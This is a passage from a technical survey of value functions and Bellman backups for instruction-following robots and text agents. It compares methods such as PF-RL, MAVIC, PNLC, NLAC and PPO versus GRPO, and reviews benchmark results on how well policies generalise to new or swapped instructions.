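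Correlations of this kind can be misleading. Macesanu and colleagues found that TOPReward's progress scores rose steadily with elapsed time whatever the robot did, yet had a correlation of about 0.8 with people's judgements. In most attempts the robot makes progress most of the time, so a score that only tracks elapsed time can do well on this test. It is harder to do well this way on the benchmark that ranks whole attempts by quality.

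### Training on both targets

*PF-RL* (Qing, Kong and colleagues, 2026) combines backups and regression in one value function. It maps the current image and a goal image, each paired with the instruction, to vectors $z_t$ and $z_g$. The value is the negative distance between them, $V = -\lVert z_t - z_g \rVert$. During training, the goal image is the last frame of the same recording. When the robot fails in later practice, the method replaces the last frame's vector with an average of the vectors from successful attempts at the task.

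One part of the loss is a Bellman backup with a cost of 1 per chunk. It uses the asymmetric loss from implicit Q-learning, which favours better-than-average outcomes. Another part moves the distance towards the number of chunks left in the recording. A third keeps the goals of different tasks apart.

The backup and the regression can give different estimates. If the costs in scene A are 4 and 12, and the choice between them is made at the next step, regression gives 8, while the asymmetric loss with PF-RL's setting of 0.7 gives 6.4. Weighting the two terms equally gives about 7.5. The regression keeps the scale of the distances realistic, but it also holds the estimate close to the recorded behaviour.

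The team removed each part in turn on LIBERO, a set of 40 simulated tasks. The figures are success rates in percent after practice.

| Training | All tasks | Ten long tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Success reward only, no progress signal | 97.1 | 96.8 |
| PF-RL without backups | 96.9 | 94.4 |
| PF-RL without regression to steps left | 96.8 | 95.2 |
| Full PF-RL | 99.1 | 99.0 |

The progress signal gave no advantage over the success reward alone when either part was missing. With both parts, it removed about two thirds of the remaining failures. However, the differences are small because all the policies had success rates close to 100%. The versions with a part missing also had only one training run each.

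PF-RL also improved on π0.5 in four tasks with a physical two-armed robot. In folding clothes, for example, successes rose from 15 to 19 in 20 trials. People corrected the robot when it got stuck during practice, and those corrections became part of the training data. PF-RL outperformed another method for learning from practice too, but no physical test removed only the backups or only the regression.

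### When the instruction changes halfway

All these methods normally assume that the instruction stays fixed. If a person changes it before the robot finishes, an ordinary Bellman backup trains the value for the old instruction using the value for the new one.

The five-cell corridor shows the error. Suppose the instruction is "go to cell 5" and the agent steps right from cell 3 to cell 4. The instruction then changes to "go to cell 1". Cell 4 has a value of 1 for the old goal and 0.81 for the new one. The correct target for the step is $0.9 \times 1 = 0.9$, but the ordinary backup gives $0.9 \times 0.81 = 0.729$. If the agent had stepped left to cell 2 before the same change, the ordinary backup would have given $0.9 \times 1 = 0.9$ instead of the correct 0.729. From these two transitions, an agent would learn to go left when told to go to cell 5.

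The ordinary backup does answer a meaningful question, which is how much reward the agent will collect from this instruction and all later ones. But an agent that maximises this total may neglect the current instruction to prepare for the next. *Robust Instruction Compliance in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* by Lin, Marchesini and colleagues (2026) presents a correction called MAVIC. When instruction $c$ changes to $c'$, it adds a term to the reward:

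$$\bar r = r + \gamma^\tau\big[V(h',c) - V(h',c')\big]$$

Here $h'$ is the agent's history of observations at the interruption, and $\tau$ is the duration of the interrupted action. The backup then adds $\gamma^\tau V(h',c')$ as usual, so the two terms for the new instruction cancel and the target becomes $r + \gamma^\tau V(h',c)$. In the corridor, this gives the correct 0.9. MAVIC therefore restores the fixed goal that the goal-conditioned Bellman equation requires. Lin and colleagues prove that an optimal policy under the corrected rewards is also optimal for each instruction separately.

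In a box-pushing task, teams of simulated robots had learned that a large box was valuable, and an instruction could tell them to leave it alone or go to smaller boxes. The robots followed 99% of instructions with MAVIC and 5% with ordinary backups. In a cooking game, robots trained with ordinary backups learned to avoid a cutting board because of penalties under some instructions, and they kept avoiding it when no instruction was active. Their average score on the normal cooking task was 3.6, compared with 122 for MAVIC and 152 for robots that never trained with instructions.

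In a warehouse task, Lin and colleagues also tried stopping the backup at an interruption and assigning a value of 0 to everything after it. With this method, the robots completed 4.4% of episodes when interruptions occurred, compared with 96.9% for MAVIC. SeeQ stops its backups at the end of a subtask, when there is no more reward to earn for it. An interrupted instruction still has value, and replacing that value with 0 teaches the agent that its last action was useless.

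Regression can't directly handle an interrupted instruction, because the recording doesn't show how long the instruction would have taken to complete. One can discard the unfinished part or treat it as a failure, but using the transition fully requires an estimate of the remaining value. A Bellman backup provides that estimate, though it will be wrong if the value function is wrong for the interrupted instruction.

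### What the Bellman step adds

The methods that use regression still improve on the recorded behaviour, but something outside the value function has to provide the improvement.

| Method | How the value function learns | How the robot improves on the recordings |
|---|---|---|
| SeeQ | Backups within a subtask | Best of eight candidates, in training and at run time |
| PF-RL | Backups and regression | Asymmetric backup, then more weight on actions that make progress |
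| RECAP | Regression to steps left | New practice after each round |
| RynnValue | Regression to seconds left | A separate learner, or a choice among predicted futures |
| Robometer | Regression to progress, and comparisons | A separate learner, or better selection of data |
| VICTR | Regression to progress labels | An example from the same stage of the task |

The evidence favours a Bellman backup when it covers a few seconds and includes a maximum over realistic actions. SeeQ's comparison with SARSA directly supports using the maximum. The evidence gives little reason to run backups over a whole task with a reward only at the end, since those values barely changed the robot's success. RynnValue's experiments also support this, because implicit Q-learning worked much better with a countdown than with the success reward alone.

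SeeQ's tests don't show whether the backup was necessary. Singh and colleagues compared whole-task regression with subtask backups, but did not try regression to the end of each subtask with the same text prediction. Over 5 to 25 seconds, such regression might do about as well as SARSA, because both estimate the value of the recorded behaviour. Separating the effect of the maximum from that of the shorter task would also require testing on more than two tasks, with more than 24 trials for each method.

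SeeQ and RynnValue also used different robots, policies and tasks, so their success rates can't be compared directly. RynnValue's target is much easier to obtain for a robot with few annotations and many successful recordings. SeeQ's backup is more useful when the policy can propose better actions than those in the data and the recordings include mistakes and recoveries.

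## Value functions for agents that act in text

When an agent shops online, answers customers or negotiates, its instructions, observations and actions are all text, so one language model can process all of them, whereas a robot's value function has to connect sentences with camera images. But a text agent may write thousands of words before it learns whether it has succeeded.

### A conversation as an MDP

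Suppose a user asks a shopping agent for a citrus deodorant for sensitive skin that costs less than $50. The agent searches, the shop returns a page of results, the agent clicks on a product, and so on until it buys something. If $q$ is the instruction, $a_i$ are the agent's actions and $o_i$ are the pages or replies it receives, the state at turn $t$ is the whole history:

$$s_t = (q, a_1, o_1, \dots, a_{t-1}, o_{t-1})$$

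Each turn adds the action and the response to the end. The reward usually comes once, when the session is over.

This state is Markov because it includes everything that has happened. An instruction such as "fetch the key, then open the door" needs no added memory, and if the user changes the instruction halfway, the change is another message in the history. The agent still can't see what the other person is thinking, but the probability of each reply depends only on the history and the agent's next message. Since $q$ is part of every state, an ordinary $Q(s,a)$ is already a goal-conditioned value function.

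The drawback of including the whole history in the state is that no state ever occurs twice. An agent also can't compute the maximum in the Bellman optimality equation by trying every action, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or parts of words) allows about $10^{94}$ possible replies of 20 tokens.

Treating each token as an action gives the agent fewer options at each step. Implicit language Q-learning (ILQL), which Snell and colleagues introduced in 2022, learns token values from recorded text using implicit Q-learning, then makes high-valued tokens more likely when the model writes. With tokens as actions, though, a conversation of ten 50-token replies takes 500 steps instead of 10. ArCHer (2024) combines the reply and token levels by learning values for whole replies and using them to train the policy that chooses the tokens.

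Researchers disagree about whether to learn one value per turn or one per token. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Turn-PPO*, argue for one per turn. Within a reply, each new state adds a single token, but between replies a whole web page may arrive at once. They say this mixture makes accurate values harder to learn. Hou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, got worse results with one value per step. They keep a value for every token the agent writes, but their temporal-difference errors skip the environment's text and connect the last token of one action to the first token of the next.

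### PNLC: the likelihood of imagined outcomes

*Planning without Search* (Hong, Dragan and Levine, 2025) makes the goal a separate input again. Its method, PNLC (planning with a natural language critic), leaves the acting language model unchanged and trains a small value function to guide it. The user's instruction stays in the state, while the goal $g$ describes a possible later state, such as "the donor wants to learn more about the charity".

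Training uses recorded sessions from an agent that need not be good at the task:

1. A language model summarises each history and converts the summary into an embedding. It also embeds the agent's "thought", the short plan that the agent writes before it acts.
2. A random later state from the same session becomes the goal, as in goal relabelling.
3. A network with two hidden layers learns $Q(s, \text{thought}, g)$ by goal-conditioned implicit Q-learning, with a reward of 1 when the state is the goal.

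Scoring thoughts instead of messages removes differences in wording that don't affect the strategy. The summaries and embeddings make histories comparable even though no two are identical.

While working, the agent writes a thought, and a language model generates two good and two bad possible outcomes. The value function scores each outcome, and the agent can use the outcomes and their scores to revise the thought. In one conversation with a sceptical donor, the agent planned to describe the charity's achievements. The value function gave 0.11 to the donor becoming interested and 0.58 to the donor remaining unconvinced. The agent then decided to address the scepticism directly and share financial reports.

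Hong and colleagues tested PNLC with GPT-4 on three tasks. In WebShop, the agent has to buy a product that meets every condition in a request. In Avalon, a five-player game of hidden identities, it has to guide its team without revealing its own role. In the third task, it asks a simulated donor, who can give up to $2, to support a charity. The table shows averages over 100 runs.

| Method | Base model | WebShop success | Avalon wins | Mean donation |
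|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting alone | GPT-4 | 27% | 21% | $0.54 |
| Tree search with 30 simulations | GPT-4 | 44% | 38% | $0.78 |
| ArCHer | GPT-2 | 32% | 19% | $0.36 |
| PNLC, one value for success, no goals | GPT-4 | 27% | 25% | $0.53 |
| PNLC, choice among five thoughts, no revision | GPT-4 | 30% | 28% | $0.61 |
| PNLC | GPT-4 | 48% | 47% | $0.87 |

The gains over prompting in the first two tasks are too large to be due to chance. PNLC's advantage over the best specialised methods is less certain. Agent Q, which searches through simulated shopping sessions, also succeeded 48% of the time in WebShop, and the best Avalon method won 42% of its games. But PNLC was faster than Agent Q in WebShop, taking about 5 seconds per decision compared with 46.

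The methods also used different base models. ArCHer trained GPT-2, a 2019 model that often wrote nonsensical replies, so its low scores are weak evidence about value-based training in general. Agent Q used Mixtral-7B. The fairest comparisons are with prompting and the two reduced versions of PNLC, which all used GPT-4. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and current models may need less help predicting how a conversation will go.

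### Why one number did not help

PNLC did almost no better than prompting when a single estimate of success replaced the four outcomes. A low estimate shows the agent only that its plan is poor, while "the donor remains unconvinced: 0.58" also suggests what to fix.

Single values may still be useful for agents that write text. In this comparison, the agent had to revise its thought in response to the number. The comparison didn't test using the number to rank several thoughts and take the highest, which is how SeeQ improves a robot's choice of action chunk. It also doesn't show how much the learned numbers contribute. A version that imagined the same outcomes without likelihoods would separate the benefit of the value function from the benefit of thinking about what could go wrong.

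The numbers also differ somewhat from the likelihoods the agent needs. Implicit Q-learning gives more weight to actions that lead to the goal, which is sensible when the agent wants to reach it. When the goal is a bad outcome, this shifts the estimate towards what would happen if the agent continued badly. Suppose half of the recorded next thoughts lead to an unconvinced donor 80% of the time and the other half 20% of the time. With the paper's weight of 0.8, the learned value is 0.68, although the average risk is 0.5 and an agent that continues well faces a risk of 0.2. Taking goals from later in the same session adds hindsight bias. The numbers are therefore better suited to comparing plans than to predicting how often an outcome will occur.

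Hong and colleagues trained a separate value function for each task, using about 2,500 recorded games for Avalon and about 2,500 conversations for the charity task. They name the need for a separate function per task as the method's main limitation. PNLC can score many imagined outcomes within one kind of task, but the data used to train a value function for shopping includes no attempts to persuade donors.

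### A Bellman equation with written values

PNLC converts text into numbers, applies the Bellman backup to them and gives the results to a language model. *Natural Language Reinforcement Learning* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses text instead of numbers. Its value function takes a state and returns a written evaluation that explains what is likely to happen and why.

In the language version of the Bellman equation for a fixed policy, prompts to a language model replace both the addition and the averaging:

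$$V^L(s) \approx G_1\Big(\big\{\,G_2\big(\text{description of the step},\ V^L(s'_n)\big)\,\big\}_{n=1}^{K}\Big)$$

For each of $K$ sampled steps, $G_2$ combines a description of the step with the evaluation of the state it leads to. $G_1$ then summarises the $K$ results into one evaluation. In the five-cell corridor, the evaluation of cell 4 might be "the goal is one step to the right". A backup at cell 3 would combine that evaluation with a step to the right and produce "go right to cell 4, and the goal is one step further".

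To improve the policy, a language model reads the evaluations of several actions and picks the most promising action. The evaluator and the policy can then learn from the new texts by ordinary fine-tuning.

Feng and colleagues first tried this in two mazes without training, using a small model, GPT-4o mini. With eight sampled continuations of three steps each, the average reward rose from −27.3 to −11.2 in one maze and from −27.1 to −12.2 in the other. Asking the model to evaluate actions without looking ahead improved the reward in the first maze but worsened it in the second.

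In Breakthrough, a board game played here on a 5 by 5 board, a model with 8 billion parameters was trained on language backups written by a model with 70 billion. It identified the side with the advantage in over 85% of test positions. The best of the models without this training, which included GPT-4o, managed 61%, where guessing gives 50%. In the same study, complete agents trained for noughts and crosses and for a small grid world did better than agents trained with standard reinforcement learning. Those agents summarised whole games instead of using backups, so their success is stronger evidence for written evaluations than for the language Bellman equation.

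### What survives without numbers

The evaluation of a state still depends recursively on one step and the evaluation of the next state, so an agent can still learn from single transitions. It can also still alternate between evaluating and improving its policy.

The convergence guarantee does not hold for value estimates written as text, because its proof relies on the discount shrinking the numerical difference between two sets of estimates, and two paragraphs of text have no such difference.

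A backup can therefore reproduce a wrong evaluation. Suppose every cell in the corridor is evaluated as "the agent will reach the goal soon", but the agent actually walks back and forth between cells 1 and 2. A backup at cell 1 combines the step to cell 2 with that evaluation, and the summary may well be the same sentence again. With numerical values and a discount of 0.9, if both cells had the same value $c$ and no step between them earned a reward, the equation would require $c = 0.9c$, so $c$ would have to be 0. Feng and colleagues compare the discount to a summary that drops distant details, but dropping details doesn't guarantee that a false claim will fade.

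Averages and maxima become unreliable when values are written as text. A summary of nine successes and one failure can read much like a summary of six successes and four failures. A language model that compares evaluations two at a time might also prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, leaving no best action. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their framework rests on analogy and still needs a theoretical foundation.

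Hong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Language Actor-Critic*, recover a guarantee by adding assumptions. Their method, NLAC, trains a language model to predict a short description of what will follow an action. The training target combines the actual next message with a predicted description of the rest. Their proof assumes that each text corresponds to a vector inside the model, that the reward is a weighted sum of features, and that combining two texts has the effect

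$$\Phi(s,a) \leftarrow \phi(s) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\Phi(s',a')\big]$$

on these vectors. This is the Bellman equation for successor features, so the vectors converge and their ordering agrees with the true values. The third assumption does most of the work, because a prompt that asks a model to combine two descriptions doesn't guarantee a discounted sum.

Convergence to the best policy also requires a reviser that finds a better action whenever one exists. The proof's only condition on the reviser is that a revised action be at least as good as the original, and a reviser that never changed anything would meet that condition without improving the policy.

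### Written and numerical values compared

NLAC's written values helped agents. The main test was τ-bench, in which an agent serves simulated customers, uses a shop's or airline's database and must follow company rules. In one case, the agent was about to change an order that the rules allowed it to change only once. NLAC predicted that the customer would ask for a second change, which the agent would be unable to make. The agent revised its action and first asked whether the customer wanted to change anything else.

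With a base model of 32 billion parameters, NLAC succeeded in 56% of retail cases, compared with 52% for PPO and 49% for GRPO, two standard methods of reinforcement learning for language models. In the game of Twenty Questions, it won 32% of the time, compared with 24% for PPO and 26% for GRPO. It had no advantage in mathematics, where the agent gives one answer and there is no later turn to predict.

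Hong and colleagues also measured how well the values predicted outcomes. They had another model convert each written critique into a probability of success, then computed the explained variance, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always predicting the average.

| Source of the value | Retail | Airline |
|---|---|---|
| Written critique, no training | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| Written critique, trained with language backups | 0.33 | 0.26 |
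| Single number, trained by Monte Carlo regression | 0.41 | 0.28 |

Language backups nearly doubled the accuracy of the critiques, including on airline cases that were not in the training data. The single number was still the better predictor, but written values produced a better agent because the agent could use the explanation to write a better action. When it instead sampled several actions and learned from the one with the best critique, retail success fell from 56% to 51%.

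### Training without a value function

Much of the reinforcement learning that produces today's language models uses no learned value function at all. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which became widespread after DeepSeek used it for its R1 model, makes several attempts at the same prompt and compares their rewards. If attempt $i$ has reward $r_i$, and the group has mean $\bar r$ and standard deviation $\sigma_r$, every token in that attempt gets the advantage

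$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_r}$$

If two of eight attempts succeed, the mean reward is 0.25, and the advantage is 1.73 for each success and −0.58 for each failure. Training makes the tokens of successful attempts more likely and those of failed attempts less likely.

The policy is still goal-conditioned, because the prompt contains the instruction. The group's mean reward also estimates the value of the starting state for this prompt. But GRPO recalculates this estimate from new attempts each time and has no estimate for any later state. If a shopping agent finds the right product and then orders the wrong size, the successful search gets the same advantage, −0.58, as the mistake. If all eight attempts fail, every advantage is 0 and the policy learns nothing from the group.

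Proximal policy optimization (PPO) trains a value network, called a critic, to estimate the expected return from each step. If the estimate rises from 0.25 to 0.8 when a search finds the product and falls to 0 when the agent orders the wrong size, these changes give the search a positive advantage and the order a negative one. A parameter $\lambda$ controls how much the advantages depend on the critic's estimates for later states, which is called bootstrapping. At $\lambda = 1$, the advantage is the actual return minus the critic's estimate for the current state.

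*GRPO-λ* (2025) lists the reasons for dropping the critic. The only reward is often a pass or fail at the end, the critic has to catch up with a policy that is already good from pretraining, and a second large network takes a lot of memory.

### When a value network is worth training

*To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) compared PPO and GRPO in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. PPO usually did better when each update used few attempts, and GRPO caught up as the number grew.

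Their explanation is that a critic makes updates less noisy but can also point them in a slightly wrong direction. More attempts average out noise but don't correct a wrong direction. They approximate the agreement between an update and the ideal one by

$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1 + \nu/B}}$$

where $B$ is the number of attempts, $\nu$ measures the noise, and $c$ is the agreement that remains with unlimited attempts. Suppose PPO has $c = 0.8$ and $\nu = 100$, and GRPO has $c = 1$ and $\nu = 1{,}000$. With 100 attempts the agreement is 0.57 for PPO and 0.30 for GRPO. With 10,000 it is 0.80 and 0.95, and the two are equal at 1,500.

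On mathematics problems with a single answer, the best version of PPO scored 2 to 3 percentage points higher than GRPO with 4 or 16 attempts per update, but GRPO matched or beat every version of PPO with 1,024 or more. On tasks that required up to 64 turns at a computer's command line, PPO led by up to 5.9 points with 128 or 512 attempts per update, and the methods tied at 2,048. To reach the same score on these tasks, PPO needed 91 hours of processor time with 128 attempts per update, while GRPO needed 342 hours with 512. With 2,048 attempts, GRPO used 18% to 29% less processor time than PPO.

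The critic had a greater advantage on longer tasks. When a simulated pendulum had to be controlled for 5, 25 or 200 steps, GRPO needed 4, 256 and 65,536 attempts per update, respectively, to overtake the version of PPO with the most bootstrapping. The language-model results are less certain, because the command-line tests had only one training run per setting. The critics were also given information hidden from the policy, such as the correct answer or the tests that would grade the work, which a critic for a real conversation would not have.

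Other comparisons mostly fit this pattern. Hou and colleagues used 128 attempts per update and found that training with a critic and one attempt per prompt beat an improved GRPO with eight attempts per prompt. The critic method scored 29.8% on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, compared with 27.0% for GRPO, and it led by about 4 points on four sets of mathematics problems that allowed Python. The developers of GLM-5.2, an open model with 750 billion parameters, used this method to train it. In NLAC's tests, which used a batch size of 1,024, PPO and GRPO performed similarly on every task. Li and colleagues found PPO more stable in WebShop and in the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, where GRPO's training often collapsed.

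GRPO also requires repeated attempts at the same task from the same starting point. That is easy with a mathematics problem, but a real customer won't repeat the same conversation. A critic can learn from one attempt at each task.

### The quality of the critic

A value network, or critic, helps training only if its estimates are good enough. *EVPO* (2026) reports that the sign of the explained variance reliably predicts whether a critic helps or harms training. Negative explained variance means that the critic predicts outcomes worse than a constant would, so subtracting its estimates adds noise.

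New critics often start in this condition. Hou and colleagues found it essential to pretrain theirs on a lot of data, and they update it twice for every policy update. *Li²SAO* (2026) tested a lighter version of their method without the pretrained critic. In that test, GRPO did better on single-answer reasoning problems, but the critic still did better on tasks with many turns, despite being far behind early in training. The paper's remedy is to start with group averages and switch to the critic once it has learned enough.

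Even a trained critic may not assign credit within an attempt as well as the shopping example suggests. *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (2026) identifies a problem it calls value flattening, in which critics distinguish good responses from bad ones but fail to track how the value changes within a response. Such a critic would give the product search and the wrong order nearly the same value.

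Bellman backups also play a small part in these successes. Wei and colleagues and Hou and colleagues both train the critic by regression to the actual return, much as RECAP does for robots, and bootstrap only to calculate the policy's advantages. In the mathematics tests, GRPO overtook only the version of PPO that bootstrapped most. In the simulated control tasks, PPO without bootstrapping scored within 0.004, on a scale from 0 to 1, of the version that bootstrapped least. Most of the critic's benefit there came from its estimate of the expected reward in each state, which regression can provide without a backup.

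## Performance on instructions never trained on

People will ask robots and shopping agents to carry out instructions they were not trained on. If such an instruction has a reward, the Bellman equation determines its correct values. But a network learns only from the backups performed in training, which cover a limited set of goals, $G_{\text{train}}$.

### Why the Bellman equation does not link goals

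Training looks for parameters that make this error small:

$$\sum_{g \in G_{\text{train}}} \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(Q(s,a,g) - R_g(s,a,s') - \gamma_g(s') \max_{a'} Q(s',a',g)\big)^2\Big]$$

Each term in the error compares values for one goal in two successive states, and no term compares values for different goals. If the network's output changes only for goals outside $G_{\text{train}}$, the error stays the same.

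Suppose an agent in the five-cell corridor trains with cells 1 to 4 as goals but never cell 5. A network with correct values for those four goals has zero training error, whatever values it returns for cell 5. It could return the values for cell 1 and send the agent the wrong way.

The agent could run backups for cell 5 on steps it has already recorded, but cell 5 would then be a training goal and would need a source of reward. Temporal-logic goals are a partial exception, because a fixed rule links the value of an instruction to the value of the part still to be done. Ordinary sentences have no such rule, so the values for a new sentence depend on how the network represents it and on what the training data contained.

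How hard an unfamiliar instruction is depends on what is new about it. The table's examples are for a robot that has trained on "put the blue cup on the shelf" and "put the red cup in the sink".

| What is new | Example | What the network needs |
|---|---|---|
| Only the wording | "Set the blue cup down on the shelf" | The same values as for the trained sentence |
| The combination | "Put the red cup on the shelf" | Separate knowledge of cups and destinations |
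| A word or object | "Put the teapot on the shelf" | Knowledge from elsewhere of what a teapot looks like |
| The kind of task | "Wipe the shelf" | Values for movements it has never practised |

Nguyen and Lee (2025), in *Language-conditioned world model improves policy generalization by reading environmental descriptions*, make similar distinctions for text that describes how a game works. Many of their test games are new in several ways at once.

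### Early tests in simulated worlds

*Zero-Shot Task Generalization with Multi-Task Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Oh, Singh and colleagues, 2017) describes an agent trained in a Minecraft world to visit, pick up or transform seven types of object. The goal input was a pair such as "pick up, pig", and training left out some of the pairs. The agent completed 99.8% of its training tasks but only 34.8% of the tasks it hadn't trained on.

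The team then added an objective that acts only on the goal vectors $\varphi$. It makes the difference between two commands the same for every object:

$$\varphi(\text{pick up, pig}) - \varphi(\text{visit, pig}) \approx \varphi(\text{pick up, cat}) - \varphi(\text{visit, cat})$$

With this objective, success on the untrained pairs rose to 99.5%. The rewards and the reinforcement learning algorithm were the same, so the improvement came from the representation of goals.

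However, the designers had to know which tasks correspond. In another test, "interact with" meant picking up some objects and transforming others, and the agent had to follow the command with objects it had never practised on. The analogy objective raised success from 2.2% to 99.7%, but it drew analogies only between objects in the same group, so it supplied the information the agent needed about the new objects.

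Regular goal vectors also aren't enough if the rest of the network combines them too simply. Suppose a value function takes the dot product of a state vector and a goal vector, and the goal vectors follow the pattern above. Its values then satisfy

$$Q(\text{red, shelf}) = Q(\text{red, sink}) + Q(\text{blue, shelf}) - Q(\text{blue, sink})$$

If the blue cup is equally far from the shelf and the sink, the last two values cancel for every action that leaves the blue cup in place. The robot correctly picks up the red cup but then carries it to the sink. Oh and colleagues avoided this restriction by passing the combined goal and observation through further layers.

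In *Environmental drivers of systematicity and generalisation in a situated agent* (2019), Hill, Lampinen and colleagues trained an agent by reinforcement learning in a simulated 3D room, without an analogy objective or pretrained language. After the agent had practised finding every object and lifting some of them, it could lift the others almost perfectly. It also put objects on a bed or tray with over 90% accuracy when it had only practised lifting those objects.

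The result depended on how varied the training was. In a smaller version with ten objects, the agent practised putting only three of them on the bed. Its accuracy on the other seven was 63%. In a comparable grid world seen from above, accuracy was 40%, but it rose to 60% when the view moved with the agent. Hill and colleagues suggest that varied, first-person views make it easier to learn what an object is regardless of where it appears.

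Training on a wider variety of objects had its clearest effect on negation. Given an instruction such as "find a not box", the agent had to go to whichever of two objects was not a box, so guessing would be right half the time. After training on negated instructions for 6 objects, the agent was right 40% of the time for new objects, rising to 60% after training on 40 objects and 78% after training on 100.

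*Human Instruction-Following with Deep Reinforcement Learning via Transfer-Learning from Text* (Hill, Mokrá and colleagues, 2020) tested unfamiliar words, whereas the tests with lifting and negation used familiar ones. The agent learned from template sentences such as "put a mug on the tray", then received sentences with synonyms or instructions typed by people. The team varied the part of the network that reads the sentence and trained every version with the same reinforcement learning method. BERT is a language model pretrained on text. The figures are accuracies in percent.

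| Reader of the sentence | Find: template | Find: synonym | Find: people's wording | Put: template | Put: two synonyms | Put: people's wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50 | 50 | 50 | 17 | 17 | 17 |
| Random word vectors | 86 | 49 | 48 | 99 | 15 | 39 |
| Untrained transformer, practice with typos | 86 | 64 | 69 | 97 | 13 | 56 |
| BERT, averaged | 93 | 77 | 76 | 99 | 57 | 49 |
| BERT, extra attention layer, practice with typos | 89 | 74 | 73 | 98 | 70 | 70 |

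All versions of the agent learned the template instructions, but those without pretraining did no better than guessing when synonyms replaced both nouns in a "put" instruction. Pretraining did not fully handle the spelling mistakes in people's instructions, and training with typos raised accuracy on those instructions considerably. Human players new to the game scored 75% and 69% on the two sets of instructions typed by people, which were often unclear, so the best agents were close to the highest accuracy the wording allowed.

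*BabyAI* (Chevalier-Boisvert, Bahdanau and colleagues, 2018) introduced a grid world with a larger set of instructions, which Cohen and colleagues later used to test logical formulas. Its small grammar produces $2.48 \times 10^{19}$ sentences, such as "open the yellow door and go to the key behind you". Imitation learning reached 77% success on the hardest level, and *BabyAI 1.1* (Hui, Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues, 2020) raised this to 90.4% by changing the network. With so many possible sentences, an agent will rarely see the same long instruction twice. But training and test instructions use the same words and grammar, so these scores measure performance on new combinations of familiar parts.

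### Reworded instructions for robots

Most recent tests use LIBERO, a set of simulated robot tasks also used to evaluate PF-RL. Its four suites of ten tasks each test spatial relations (Spatial), different objects (Object), different goals in one scene (Goal) and longer tasks (Long). Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that the standard test repeats the training tasks with barely visible changes in the objects' starting positions. A score of 98% therefore doesn't show how well a policy follows new instructions.

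In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) rewrote the instructions in richer and more complex language and tested ten versions of VLA policies. Success rates fell by 25 percentage points on average. The smallest drop was 14 points (97.6% to 83.6%), for a version of OpenVLA-OFT, and the largest was 50 points (76.5% to 26.8%), for the older OpenVLA. A newer policy tested in *RoboSeed* (2026) scored 96.75% on the standard tasks and 83.86% with rewritten instructions.

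*LIBERO-PRO* contains both paraphrases and changed tasks, such as a request for a different object. Zhou and colleagues reported a near-total collapse in performance on the changed tasks. However, *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (Chen, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes a fault in the released code, which gave the robot the original instruction but scored it on the new one. With the fault corrected, the success rates in percent were:

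| Suite | π0.5: trained | π0.5: paraphrase | π0.5: changed task | GR00T: trained | GR00T: paraphrase | GR00T: changed task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 98.4 | 98.0 | 53.0 | 93.6 | 88.8 | 51.4 |
| Object | 98.6 | 99.0 | 11.0 | 95.6 | 97.6 | 9.0 |
| Goal | 96.4 | 94.6 | 21.2 | 94.2 | 93.8 | 10.0 |
| Long | 91.8 | 90.8 | 17.0 | 89.0 | 88.4 | 10.2 |

On average, paraphrasing the instruction lowered each policy's success rate by about one point, while changing the task lowered it by about 71 points for π0.5 and about 73 for GR00T N1.7, another VLA. The changed tasks were feasible, since a hand-written program with access to the objects' exact positions completed 90 of 100 attempts in the Object suite. Tasks further from the training data are harder still, as π0.5's few successes on Macesanu and colleagues' new tasks showed.

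### Blank and swapped instructions

A robot can also score well on paraphrases by ignoring the instruction. Fei and colleagues found that OpenVLA-OFT did almost as well on the Object suite without an instruction. *LangForce* (2026) describes a model trained without instructions that completed 44.6% of attempts at 24 simulated tabletop tasks, compared with 47.8% for a version trained with them. In these tests, the scene usually shows which task to do.

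The instruction matters when the scene doesn't identify the task. All ten tasks in the Goal suite share one scene. *Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) replaced every instruction with a generic command such as "do something" and tested π0, an earlier relative of π0.5. Its success rate was only 2.2% on Goal, compared with 43.4% on the Object suite. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) replaced instructions with unrelated sentences and scored π0.5 on the original tasks. Its success rate fell from 98% to 65% on Object and from 98% to 12% on Goal.

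Jiang and colleagues tested whether a policy follows the instruction when it conflicts with the scene's usual task. They kept the scene the same and asked for a different object within reach. Two of the four policies were world-action models, which also learn to predict video. The table shows the percentage of trials in which each policy completed the task with the newly requested object and with the original one.

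| Policy | Setting | New object | Original object |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | Simulation | 11.5 | 69.5 |
| GR00T N1.7 | Simulation | 0.5 | 90.9 |
| FastWAM (world-action) | Simulation | 0.0 | 95.0 |
| LingBot-VA (world-action) | Simulation | 1.3 | 84.4 |
| π0.5 | Real robot | 5.8 | 74.2 |
| GR00T N1.7 | Real robot | 3.3 | 90.8 |

The robots could complete the task, but they usually did so with the wrong object. Training in the simulated suite had covered every object, so the words were familiar and only the combination of instruction and scene was new.

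Results vary between policies. In *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), OpenVLA-OFT carried out the swapped instruction in 28% of LIBERO-Object episodes, the scene's usual task in 30% and neither in 42%. LIBERO may make policies look less responsive to language than they would be elsewhere. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) notes that the benchmark's instructions are short and formulaic, and that its constrained scenes can make up for unclear wording.

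These experiments score policies, but value functions need the same test. One could keep the image and the proposed actions fixed, change the object in the instruction, and check whether the ranking of the actions changes. A method like SeeQ, which ranks eight proposals from an existing policy, could fail on a new instruction even with a perfect value function, because the policy may not propose a correct action. In simulation, GR00T made a committed move towards the newly requested object in only 1.3% of trials. If each proposal independently had that chance of being correct, a set of eight would include a correct one only about 10% of the time.

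### Why training allows robots to ignore the sentence

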